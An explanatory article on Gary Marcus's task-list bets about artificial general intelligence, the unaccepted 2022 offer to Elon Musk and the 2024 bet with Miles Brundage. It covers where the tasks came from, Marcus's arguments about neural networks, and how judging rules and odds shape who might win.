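# Gary Marcus's task-list bets on artificial general intelligence by 2027 and 2029

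## The two bets and the people who made them

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of how companies build artificial intelligence, has expressed his doubts through two bets, each based on a list of tasks. In May 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, $100,000 against Musk's forecast that AI would match the breadth of human intelligence by 2029. The offer listed five tasks, and Marcus would lose if AI could do at least three of them in 2029. Musk never replied. In December 2024 Marcus made a second bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left the AI company OpenAI. It lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027.

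Only the 2024 bet has two parties. Marcus publicly proposed terms for a bet with Musk in 2022, but Musk never accepted, so nobody will owe money on it in 2029. The 2024 bet reuses four of the five tasks from that offer in much the same words.

### Some terms

Both bets are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people use in several senses. Marcus gave his definition in the open letter containing the 2022 offer, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. He uses AGI to mean any intelligence that is general and flexible, with "resourcefulness and reliability" that match or exceed a human's. A week later, he reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was happy with this definition. Marcus credits Legg with coining the term in its current usage, so Legg's agreement carries some weight, though Marcus is the source for it.

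OpenAI defines AGI differently, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, an article on Brundage's departure from the company. A system that did most paid work better than people do, but occasionally failed in ways no competent person would, might well meet that definition. It would probably not meet Marcus's, which requires reliability comparable to a human's. Much of the later disagreement about who is winning is about reliability.

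Most of the systems that people now try on these tasks are language models, AI systems trained to predict text. Given some text, a language model estimates which words are likely to come next, adds some, and repeats. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A hallucination is a statement that such a system presents as fact but that has no basis in its sources, such as a citation to a court case that never took place. Hallucinations are a risk because the models predict likely text, and a likely-sounding sentence can be false.

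A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Marcus sometimes uses the word more loosely, for the tasks in his own offer. Neither list comes with fixed test problems, apart from a later amendment to the 2024 task on mathematical proofs. A high benchmark score can therefore be evidence that a system can do one of the tasks without settling whether it can.

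### The offers to Musk

On 30 May 2022 Musk tweeted to Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that 2029 felt like a pivotal year. "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then," he wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022), adding that he hoped for people on Mars too. On Twitter, Marcus offered a bet. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, suggested placing it on Long Bets, a website for public wagers with charitable stakes. The open letter followed on 31 May.

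Marcus was by then a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He had founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, and had written the book *Rebooting AI* with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university. Davis also helped him draw up the five tasks.

The letter gives several reasons for doubting the date. One is that Musk said in 2015 that truly self-driving cars were two years away and, by Marcus's account, had said much the same every year since. Marcus writes at most length about outliers, or unusual situations. The AI techniques of the day learned from very large collections of examples, in which common situations appear many times and rare ones hardly at all. A system therefore handles common situations well and looks more capable than it is. People get through rare situations by reasoning from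 incomplete information, which Marcus thought the systems could not do. His example was a Tesla that had crashed into a $3 million jet in a mostly empty airport a few weeks earlier, after its owner "summoned" it.

Marcus also said that intelligence has many parts. He thought deep learning (training large artificial neural networks on data, the technique behind nearly all recent AI) was decent at recognising objects but much weaker at planning, reading or language comprehension. He added that engineers lacked a good method for building complex cognitive systems, so fixing one fault often created another. He argued that seven years might be too short to invent the missing tools and get them out of the laboratory, though he did not call any of these problems unsolvable.

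Marcus argues that deep learning will need a good deal of help from other techniques, but his offer depends only on results. If AI built on deep learning alone could do three of the five tasks in 2029, he would lose.

Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, soon matched the $100,000, bringing the total to $200,000, as he recounts in *My $100,000 bet for Elon Musk* in Dialogue Review. Within days, more backers had raised it to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a writer who co-founded Long Bets, offered to host the wager there. On 3 June, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in Fortune, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, that the organisers of the World Summit AI conference had offered to stage a debate. They added that Ben Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher who was not sceptical about the goal, thought the tests would mark real progress. On 7 June, Marcus noted that he had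 heard nothing from Musk.

Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that the bet was meant to make public figures who talk up the near future of AI stand by what they say. Half a million dollars was little money to Musk, they wrote, but a lot to them. They thought careless talk of imminent AGI could frighten some people and distract others from the faults of the AI already in use. Marcus also told VentureBeat (2022) that pronouncements like Musk's were hastening an "all-in-rush on current technology" when the field needed to step back and face its hard problems. He said he would welcome a public debate "with or without cash on the line".

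Musk made a bolder forecast in April 2024. In an interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. Morris (2024) pointed out in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* that Musk had previously given 2029 as his date for full AGI. Morris also noted that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially those about products he is trying to sell, and that he was then seeking billions from investors for his AI company, xAI.

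Marcus responded by offering to bet $1 million. Damion Hankejh, an investor, raised the offer to $10 million almost immediately, and Marcus put the larger sum in the title of a new open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. The offer covered only Musk's forecast for 2025. Marcus left out Musk's other claim, that the "sentient compute" of AI would exceed that of all humans in five years, because he did not understand what it meant.

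Musk again did not answer, and his representatives did not reply when the Wall Street Journal asked about the bet. A reader of Marcus's newsletter set up a prediction market on whether Musk would accept. Marcus reported in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that 93% of participants, himself included, thought Musk would not.

This second offer was much safer for Marcus than the first. He read Musk as predicting that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do, so he and Hankejh would win if they found just one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not. In the 2022 offer, Musk's side could fail at two tasks out of five and still win. Marcus more or less conceded this, saying, "If I were Elon, I wouldn't take the bet either." Musk's silence is therefore hard to interpret. He may not have believed his own forecast, but he may also have believed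 a looser version of it, or he may simply ignore challenges on the internet.

On 31 August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote that he had offered another $1 million and had again heard nothing. Musk's new deadline is the same as the one in Marcus's bet with Brundage, and Marcus wrote in the same post that AI had solved "approximately zero" of that bet's ten tasks.

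### The bet with Brundage

Marcus had more success with Brundage. The two published their agreement on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a joint text on Marcus's newsletter. They introduce Marcus as a noted sceptic of generative AI and Brundage as "bullish on AI progress". They do not say who approached whom, but they explain that they took the tasks from two sets Marcus had already published, leaving out anything that involved physical action. They date those sets to 2023 and 2024, but the first is the one in the open letter of May 2022.

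Brundage had spent six years at OpenAI, where he led the Policy Research team and later the AGI Readiness team. He had previously worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at a US government energy research agency, according to *Miles Brundage*, a profile by IFP, a think tank where he is a fellow. He left OpenAI in October 2024, and the company disbanded the AGI Readiness team at the same time. He wrote on leaving that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that the world wasn't either, in a passage quoted in the article *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. By "ready" he meant roughly able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely and to good effect.

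Brundage expects very rapid progress by default, but in the joint text he says he is not sure that pace is ideal and thinks there should be "brakes". His work since then fits that position. In January 2026, he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that argues for outside audits of the most advanced AI models (Fortune, 2026).

Marcus too worries about rapid technical progress without major progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. He and Brundage disagree about what AI will be able to do by a certain date. They state explicitly that the bet doesn't reflect whether either of them wants AGI, or wants it soon.

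Marcus and Brundage say their bet is meant to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions, and the money goes to charity whoever wins. Brundage also wanted a trackable test of views he had already stated, which is why he accepted odds of ten to one against himself. He wins if AI succeeds at eight of the ten tasks, which both men agreed in advance would be strong evidence that the "general" in artificial general intelligence had been achieved. Musk made no such agreement about the 2022 list. Marcus had invited him to get in touch to settle the ground rules, but they never settled them.

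### The tasks

The table below gives each task a short label and its number in each list. The 2022 offer describes the tasks as things AI will not be able to do in 2029, while the 2024 bet describes them as things AI must be able to do by the end of 2027. The 2024 bet drops one task, cooking, and adds six.

| Label | What AI has to do | 2022 offer | 2024 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Watch a film and explain its plot, characters and motives; the 2024 version adds knowing when to laugh and summarising without spoilers or inventions | 1 | 1 |
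| Novels | Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | 2 | 2 |
| Cooking | Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | 3 | – |
| Programs | Reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language specification or by working with a non-expert | 4 | 6 |
| Proofs | Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | 5 | 10 |
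| Obituaries | Write engaging brief biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | – | 3 |
| Video games | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | – | 4 |
| Legal briefs | Write cogent, persuasive briefs without inventing any cases | – | 5 |
| Books | Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction with little or no human involvement | – | 7 |
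| Screenplays | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement | – | 8 |
| Discoveries | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | – | 9 |

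## Why these tasks were chosen

Marcus had been proposing tests for AI since 2014. The two lists reuse several tests that he, Davis and others had described, and some he wrote in April 2024 to answer Musk.

### From the Turing test to a list

In June 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded about a third of a contest's judges that it was human. The contest was a version of the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine passes if the people questioning it take it for a person. Goostman posed as a sarcastic 13-year-old from Odessa and dodged questions. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, it replied "Something between 2 and 4". In an interview on WKNO FM (2014), Marcus called this "kind of a gullibility test".

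Marcus proposed a replacement, the "comprehension challenge", on the New Yorker's website. A program would watch any television programme or YouTube video and answer questions about it. In Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, one of Marcus's sample questions is why Walter White, the main character of "Breaking Bad", considered having his partner killed. A program can't answer such a question with jokes or evasions. The film task in both bets comes from this challenge.

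Paritosh and Marcus (2016), in *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*, extended the idea to books. They imagined giving a machine a spy thriller so new that nobody had put study notes online, then asking who leaked the secrets and why the hero flew to Moscow. They pointed out that exams for people leave out anything obvious to every reader, which a machine may well get wrong. To collect such questions, they designed a game for three players. A reader and a judge have the story, and a guesser doesn't. The reader and the guesser answer the same questions, and the judge tries to tell which of them has the story. Every answer goes on a shared board, so the guesser gradually learns the story. Once the judge can do no better than chance, the questions on the board cover roughly what a reader would know. Neither bet adopted so systematic a method. For the novel task, Marcus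 refers instead to *Rebooting AI*, where he and Davis explain what it takes to go beyond the literal text.

Marcus had meanwhile set out to replace the Turing test with two other AI researchers, Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso. They soon gave up on finding a single test, deciding that intelligence, like athletic ability, has to be tested in several events. In January 2015 they gathered about 50 researchers in Texas. *Beyond the Turing Test* (Marcus, Rossi and Veloso, 2016) introduced the resulting proposals, including Hiroaki Kitano's call for AI that makes Nobel-worthy discoveries. In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus gave a short list of his own: comprehension, school science questions, video games in which skill at one carries over to another, and a robot that could put up a tent or assemble IKEA shelves.

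Marcus adapted the five tasks of 2022 from something he and Davis had just written at the request of a person working with Metaculus, a forecasting platform where many people estimate the probabilities of future events. That may be why each task is a short statement with a year attached. The cooking task extends a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make a cup of coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Davis framed the proof task, according to a footnote to the 2024 bet. Marcus doesn't name an earlier version of the programming task.

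### The theory behind the list

Marcus bases his argument about rare cases on how neural networks learn. In training, a network produces an output for each example, and an algorithm adjusts the connections between the network's units to bring that output closer to the right one. After many rounds, the network's mapping from inputs to outputs fits the examples. The network can usually handle a new case that lies among the examples, which Marcus calls interpolation. A case that lies beyond all of them requires extrapolation, and training has not adjusted the network towards the right answer there.

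In 1997, Marcus trained small networks to return whatever number they received, written in binary. He used only even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so the right final digit was 0 in every example. The networks then correctly copied some even numbers they had never seen, such as 6 and 14, but when given 15 (1111), they returned 14 (1110). A person sees at once that the rule is to copy the input, but the networks had learned that the last digit is always 0. Adding units or layers did not help.

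These networks had at most three layers, and Marcus conceded in 2018 that they were simpler than the systems then in use. For newer systems he relied on other people's experiments. Researchers at the company Vicarious found that a DeepMind system that had learned the Atari game Breakout failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen question-answering models on passages with misleading sentences inserted, and average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

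Getting from these failures to a forecast about AGI requires a further argument. Any particular odd event is rare, but there are so many kinds that a system working in the open world keeps running into them, and collecting more examples helps only with the kinds collected. Marcus granted that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. His dispute with people who expect larger networks and more data to be enough is therefore partly about whether examples can cover so much of the world that the remainder stops mattering. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) argues that they can cover a closed domain such as the board game Go, but not everyday life. Its example of an unexpected problem is the Apollo 13 mission, whose astronauts had to improvise a fix for an air filter while they were running out of air. The experiments on older networks don't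 settle the question, since they are weak evidence about systems trained on vastly more data.

Marcus drew on Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl for his view that intelligence has many parts. They wrote that seeing a colour "works differently than planning a vacation". If so, success at one kind of task doesn't reliably predict success at another, so a test of general intelligence has to include different kinds of tasks.

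Language models complicate this argument somewhat, because training them only to predict text gave them a wide range of abilities. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, a former director of research there, argued that such models already amounted to AGI. Marcus and Davis replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus 2023) that the models of the day could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, although their training data presumably explained both. They added that a technology often turns out to be useful for something new. Graphics chips designed for video games now train neural networks, but that doesn't make the chips AGI.

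The remaining argument is that neural networks are hard to repair. When an ordinary program goes wrong, an engineer can read the code, where the variables have meaningful names, and rule out causes one by one. A network consists of millions or billions of numbers that engineers can identify only by position. They can collect more data, add layers, retrain and test again, but they can't trace the fault in the same way. In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou said that engineers build aircraft out of simpler systems whose performance they can guarantee, but that machine learning offers no comparable guarantees. Marcus had this difficulty in mind when he warned Musk that repairs tend to create new faults.

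Marcus has not published a list matching each task to a weakness, but his papers make most of the connections fairly clear. The wording of the tasks also helps, since words such as "arbitrary" and "new" are meant to keep a system from relying on familiar examples, and words such as "reliably" rule out a system that is right only most of the time.

| Task | Claimed weakness it probes | Wording that makes it harder |
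|---|---|---|
| Films | Inferring motives and causes that nobody states | "previously unseen" |
| Novels | The same, over a whole book | "going beyond the literal text" |
| Cooking | Acting in surroundings unlike those in training | "arbitrary kitchen" |
| Programs | Staying dependable when many parts interact | "reliably", "bug-free" |
| Proofs | Handling abstractions and symbols exactly | "arbitrary" |
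| Obituaries | Keeping to the facts | "without obvious hallucinations" |
| Video games | Learning from little data and carrying skills over | "almost any new" |
| Legal briefs | Keeping to the facts | "without hallucinating any cases" |
| Books, screenplays, discoveries | No single weakness | "little or no human involvement" |

The programming task matches Marcus's criticism least closely. He complains that people can't debug neural networks, but the task is to write ordinary code, which a neural network can run and test as a programmer would. A network that people can't debug could therefore still write good software.

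### What changed in 2024

Unlike the other tasks, the books, screenplays and discoveries in the last row seem to appear first in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, the essay Marcus wrote in April 2024 in answer to Musk's forecast for 2025. Marcus offered Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries as counterexamples, describing them as things some of the most skilled people manage "at least occasionally".

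He also listed eleven things that ordinary people do. Seven were physical, such as driving in an unfamiliar place, riding a mountain bike along forest trails, cleaning an unfamiliar house and babysitting. The other four were the tasks involving films, video games, obituaries and legal briefs.

The bet with Brundage combines these two lists with the one from 2022. Marcus and Brundage dropped all physical tasks because they didn't want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. That left seven tasks from the April essay, four for ordinary people and three for the most skilled, plus the tasks about novels, programs and proofs from the letter to Musk. Marcus defended the letter's five tasks in a 2023 essay, which may explain why the bettors misdate the letter to that year.

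Dropping the physical tasks made the bet easier to judge, but it also removed those for which Marcus's argument about rare cases is perhaps most persuasive. In the letter to Musk, he wrote that a domestic robot needs far more general intelligence than a self-driving car because every home is different and has its own dangers. Roads follow much the same pattern from one town to the next.

Marcus and Brundage say that four of their ten tasks are ones you might expect of ordinary adults, two need expert ability and four are at the limits of the most proficient humans. They don't say which tasks belong to which group. If the groups follow the order of the list, the tasks about films, novels, obituaries and video games are in the first group, legal briefs and programs are in the second, and books, screenplays, discoveries and proofs are in the third. That would put legal briefs in a harder group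 than in April, when Marcus counted them among the things ordinary people do. The change would be sensible, since few people without legal training could write a persuasive brief.

### Whether the list asks for too much

Several readers who commented on Marcus and Brundage's text pointed out that most people will never write a prize-worthy screenplay, yet nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. One thought the three prize-calibre tasks were "verging on 'super' intelligence", and another said they were beyond 99.99999% of people.

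Shane Legg had made a similar complaint in 2023. He defined AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and said that some people now set the bar so high "that most humans wouldn't pass it". Marcus replied in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that people are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person. He argued that a general intelligence should do what people ask of it when it can, and recognize and decline what it can't do.

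Marcus also denied that he had raised the bar. He wrote that ordinary, untrained people can do three of the five tasks from 2022 but not the other two, and that the field had thought the tasks reasonable. His earlier work supports him, since in 2020 he called the flexibility and reliability of an ordinary adult "a modest goal", less ambitious than AGI. The definition that Legg approved in 2022 doesn't specify which humans AI has to match, so he and Marcus could both accept it with different standards in mind.

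The calculator comparison justifies only some of the tasks. A calculator has to do its job correctly every time, so the comparison is a good reason to require legal briefs without invented cases, and even bug-free code, which professional programmers seldom produce at that length. It doesn't justify requiring a Pulitzer-calibre book, since a calculator doesn't have to do anything brilliant.

The objection also matters more for Brundage's bet than for the 2022 offer. Musk's side could have won the 2022 offer with films, novels and cooking alone, which are all within reach of ordinary people. Even if AI manages all six tasks for ordinary adults and experts, Brundage still needs two of the hardest four, and at least one of those must be a book, a screenplay or a discovery of prize calibre. Probably no living person could do eight of the ten. The bettors agreed only on what eight successes would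 show. If AI managed seven, Marcus would win, but the result would be poor evidence that AI lacked general intelligence.

The best defence of the list is that it requires one system to do many unlike tasks, which keeps a program that can do only one remarkable thing from counting as general. One reader suggested that something like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, might pass the discovery task by itself, since its developers had just won a Nobel Prize. AlphaFold still wouldn't count as general, because it can't follow a film.

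This defence justifies having many tasks, but not making them so hard. Ten varied tasks that any adult could do would exclude AlphaFold just as well. Marcus could reply that easy tasks are easier to pass from memory. The answers to a test may be in a model's undisclosed training data, as he warned in his 2023 essay, but a truly new scientific discovery can't be. Yet a film released last week can't be there either, and the film task already asks for one the system hasn't seen. The prize-calibre tasks make more sense as an answer to Musk's claim about AI smarter than any human, which is what Marcus wrote them for.

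The psychologist Steven Pinker has worked with Marcus on how children learn language. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he approves of the way Marcus and Davis test AI systems but considers the concept of "general intelligence" meaningless. He makes an exception for the general factor that psychologists extract from IQ scores, which he compares to horsepower, a meaningful measure that doesn't explain how a car moves. If Pinker is right, the bet can still establish which of ten difficult things AI can do by the end of 2027, but the total can't measure how general its intelligence is, because there is no such property to measure.

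## How a winner would be decided

Marcus wins either bet if AI fails at three of the tasks, so the longer 2024 list improves his chances. The table below shows by how much, assuming that AI has the same chance of success at every task and that success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at another.

| Chance of success at each task | Chance of at least three out of five | Chance of at least eight out of ten |
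|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 70% | 84% | 38% |
| 80% | 94% | 68% |
| 90% | 99% | 93% |

If AI had an 80% chance of succeeding at each task, someone betting against Marcus on the 2022 terms would almost certainly win, while Brundage would win about two times in three.

### The rules of the 2022 offer

Marcus left most of the rules open in 2022. He asked for three successes because, he said, one or two wouldn't show that anyone had "nailed the general part" of AGI. He didn't propose odds, so each side would presumably have risked the same amount. Musk would then have come out ahead on average if his chance of winning was above 50%. Marcus also didn't say who would decide whether AI had done a task.

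Marcus also didn't say whether "in 2029" meant the start or the end of the year. A user noted this ambiguity when turning the proof task into a question on Manifold, a site where users write questions about the future and trade on the answers, mostly in play money. The user chose the end of the year for the question, titled *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*.

A bigger gap was that the original offer didn't require a single system to do all three tasks. Musk's side could have won with one program that read novels, another that wrote software and a robot that cooked. Marcus added the requirement in June 2024, saying that three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". This fits the reason he had given for asking for three tasks, but he added it two years after other people had started forecasting the result.

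Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, posted the five tasks on Metaculus as separate questions in June 2022. Scott Alexander looked at the forecasts in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022) and concluded that Musk would probably win, and that anyone with a spare $500,000 could expect to make some money by taking his place. Adding up the answers overstates Musk's chances under the amended terms if different systems can satisfy the separate questions.

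### The rules of the 2024 bet

Marcus and Brundage must both agree on a panel of judges, who decide whether AI has managed eight of the ten tasks. They give the judges broad discretion, including the freedom to consult anyone and to take months to decide, so the result may not arrive until well into 2028.

The agreement still named no judges in June 2026, and Marcus told a reader that he isn't one. Both men must agree on the judges, which keeps either from packing the panel, but they have no rule for what happens if they can't agree. That could well become a problem. Choosing the panel at the start would have been easier, because by late 2027 many of the people qualified to judge will probably have said in public which tasks they think AI can do, and each man will be able to guess how a candidate would vote.

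The rule on how many systems may share the work is looser than Marcus's amended rule for 2022. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree. Marcus and Brundage point out that nobody expects a person to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay without having seen a film or written a script. The tailoring must be reasonably cheap, and the result can't be a "completely bespoke system designed for a single task". One model with different instructions, software tools and some extra training for each task would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether Brundage could combine a screenplay from one company's model with a scientific discovery from another's. Marcus and Brundage leave that to the judges, who may also rule on how general the successful systems are.

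The judges have to decide what is technically feasible, which may be more than anyone has done. Marcus and Brundage didn't want AI to be marked as failing a task only because no company saw any money in it. AI gets credit if people could have made it succeed by the end of 2027 at modest cost. As a guide, they suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task.

This clause helps Brundage, but perhaps less than it seems to. Judges can hardly know that a task is feasible until somebody tries it. Trying eight tasks at the full allowance would take $8 million and 80 person-weeks, for a bet worth $22,000, and the agreement doesn't say who would pay. This hardly matters for a film summary or an obituary, which can be tried for very little money. But for a scientific discovery, the judges will mostly have to rely on what companies and researchers have done for their own reasons,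 which the clause was supposed to make unnecessary.

The ten person-weeks are also hard to reconcile with the requirement that AI produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with "little or no human involvement". The natural reading is that people may spend that time setting up the system but may not help with the work itself. Judges would still have to decide when instructions become help, since someone who includes a detailed plot, for example, has done part of the screenwriter's job.

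### The odds

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Let p be the probability that Brundage wins. His expected gain in dollars is then

2,000p − 20,000(1 − p)

which is zero when p = 20/22, or about 91%. At any lower probability he should expect to lose on average.

Marcus comes out ahead on average if his chance of winning is above 9%, so even someone who thought Brundage would probably win could sensibly take Marcus's side. The two men later added a note saying that the odds don't indicate a lack of confidence on Marcus's part. That is correct, but the odds don't show that he was confident either, since accepting them implies only that he put his chance of winning above 9%.

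Both men also pledged to donate their stakes whatever happens, so charities get $22,000 in either case and the winner chooses which ones. If Brundage cares where the money goes, the break-even point stays the same, because he would gain control of Marcus's $2,000 if he won and lose control of his own $20,000 if he lost. If he and Marcus favoured the same charities, only their reputations would be at stake.

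If the ten tasks were independent and equally likely to be achieved, AI would need a chance of about 89% at each to give Brundage a 91% chance of winning. But the tasks are far from equally hard. A much more favorable assumption for Brundage is that AI is certain to manage every task except books, screenplays and discoveries, so he needs only one of those three. If AI has a chance q at each, the chance that it fails at all three is (1 − q)³. This can be no more than 1/11, so q has to be at least about 55%.

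A 55% chance is already high for work of that calibre, and two of the calculation's assumptions favour Brundage. The first is that AI succeeds at all seven other tasks. If it fails at just one of them, he needs two of the three prize-calibre tasks, and the required chance rises to about 81% each. The second is that the three are independent, which they probably aren't. Books and screenplays both depend on telling a long story well, so a system that can't write one probably can't write the other. If AI always succeeds or fails at both together, Brundage has two chances instead of three and needs about 70% for each.

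Other forecasters gave Brundage a much lower chance of winning than the 91% these odds require. An early forecast by 54 people, on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, gave him 17%. If they were right, his expected loss was about $16,000. One bet can't show whether somebody's probabilities are generally sound, and a person who is rightly 91% sure still loses one such bet in eleven. But 17% and 91% are so far apart that the result will be some evidence about which was closer. Marcus is about nine times as likely to win if 17% was right as if 91% was, and Brundage is about five times as likely to win if 91% was right.

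### The amendments on obituaries and proofs

Marcus and Brundage have amended two of the tasks to require that the biographies and obituaries match New York Times obituaries in length and quality. This gives the judges something to compare with, whereas "engaging" and "brief" gave them very little guidance. It probably also makes the tasks harder, because Marcus had listed obituaries among the things ordinary people do, and professionals write the ones in the New York Times.

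The change to the proof task is more elaborate. It came out of a discussion between Davis and Daniel Litt, a mathematician who had raised concerns about the task's structure. Marcus and Brundage don't spell out the concerns, but the revision suggests one of them. A computer can check a published proof completely only if it has the earlier theorems the proof relies on, and the theorems those rely on, in a form it can process. Mathematicians have built libraries of theorems in this form, but the libraries cover only part of mathematics. Taken literally, the original task could have required AI to rewrite a great deal of other people's work in that form before it got to the proof in question.

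Under the revised rule, the test uses only proofs that quote theorems and definitions already in those libraries, or that someone can trace back to the libraries by reading no more than N further pages. In June 2026, N was still "TBA". The AI gets 20 papers with such proofs, from different areas of mathematics, and must succeed with all 20, although the judges make the final decision.

Marcus and Brundage describe the revision as a softening. The restriction on papers does make the task easier, but the requirement to get all 20 proofs right is severe. If a system gets each proof right with probability r, and its mistakes are independent, it passes with probability r²⁰. A system that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of passing, and one that is right 99% of the time has an 82% chance. For a 91% chance, a system would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. If the rule allowed one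 mistake, the system that is right 95% of the time would have a 74% chance of passing.

Mistakes probably won't be independent, and if they aren't, the requirement that proofs come from different areas of mathematics matters a good deal. Suppose a system translates proofs perfectly in 19 areas but can't translate any in a twentieth. It is right 95% of the time overall, but it will always fail the test if the judges take one paper from each area.

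A perfect score of 20 out of 20 also wouldn't establish that AI can handle "arbitrary" proofs, because a system that is right only 90% of the time would still pass about one time in eight. The rules don't limit the number of attempts either. If three systems that are each right 95% of the time took the test independently, the chance that at least one passed would be 0.74. A reader who commented on Marcus and Brundage's text thought the whole bet was open to this kind of cherry-picking. His example was a single legal brief that happens to contain no invented cases. Only the proof task has a stated number of trials.

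By the same arithmetic, a system that invents one citation in a hundred and doesn't check its work has only about a 60% chance of writing a 50-citation legal brief with no invented cases.

### Turning vague words into tests

Someone has to turn words such as "reliably", "competent" and "arbitrary" into things people can check. Metaculus does this with detailed resolution criteria, the written conditions under which a question counts as yes or no. Its criteria for the cooking task, which also appear in Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, include a failure rate of no more than 1% and a minimum of twenty dishes. Twenty dishes are too few to measure such a rate, since a single failure is already 5%. Even with these criteria, Metaculus administrators use their discretion to decide whether a robot has qualified.

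A machine can meet detailed criteria without having the ability people had in mind. A commenter on *A model/ensemble of models will achieve >90% on the MATH dataset* argued that this could easily happen with a condition about a robot that handles dishes. The robot might work only under certain lighting, with one design of dishwasher and with a radio chip glued to every piece of cutlery. In the extreme case, a huge machine with vibrating trays and an electromagnet could sort the dishes with almost no intelligence. Detailed criteria can also make a bettor who was right in substance lose on a technicality. A later *Mantic Monday* from Astral Codex Ten explains that the prediction-market term for such a person is "rulescuck".

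One clear advantage of numerical thresholds is that a bettor can see when he is losing. Barnett and a partner bet that no more than one of several AI milestones would occur by the end of 2025. Some milestones were benchmark scores, and another was Tesla's self-driving software making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett wrote before the deadline that they would very likely lose. He could see them winning only if something strange happened, such as people no longer publishing results on the benchmarks. He admitted that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones, and that past trends already pointed to a loss.

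On Manifold, a question's author often decides the answer. The questions on Marcus's proof, programming and novel tasks all state that the judgement will be "by me, not Gary Marcus". For the proof task, the author will accept an AI that can translate at least 75% of the proofs in mathematics papers posted on the preprint site arXiv in 2029. Traders who asked for details learned that the translation must be true to the original and include the statement of the theorem. For *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, the author plans to give the AI a whole novel published after its training and ask questions about it. For the programming task, *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* requires code with no more bugs than a human would leave, instead of "bug-free" code.

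This method lets traders question the person who will decide, but the author's version of a task can be much easier than Marcus's. An AI that translated exactly 75% of proofs would satisfy the Manifold question. At the same success rate, it would have about a 0.3% chance of translating all 20 papers in the 2024 bet. The comparison is rough because the 2024 bet excludes papers that depend on too much unformalised mathematics.

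The method also depends on one person being impartial and still available in 2030. On Manifold, a user who posted a question about other predictions by Marcus chose to resolve it by "general consensus", because Marcus's scoring of his own past predictions was debatable. The user admitted that this standard was poorly defined and so declined to bet. When someone else offered tighter criteria, the user replied that they were better defined but not necessarily better at reaching the correct result. According to a notice on a newer copy of the proof-task question, Manifold manages and resolves it, so the user who promised to judge it may not do so.

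The judges of the 2024 bet can refuse to credit a machine that exploits a loophole. Companies will also find it hard to train a system for a test that nobody has written yet. But Marcus and Brundage can't know the standard in advance, and two reasonable judges may apply different ones. A discussion under their text shows how one judge could accept an answer that another would reject. A reader asked how an AI should deal with films that confuse people, such as "No Country for Old Men", whose viewers disagree about whether the killer Anton Chigurh murders a woman near the end. Marcus said that when filmmakers leave something ambiguous, he would count "hard to say" as a great answer if it came with considerations on each side. Another reader insisted that the film settles the matter, because Chigurh looks at the soles of his shoes as he leaves her house, and that an AI that missed this was "certainly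 not AGI".

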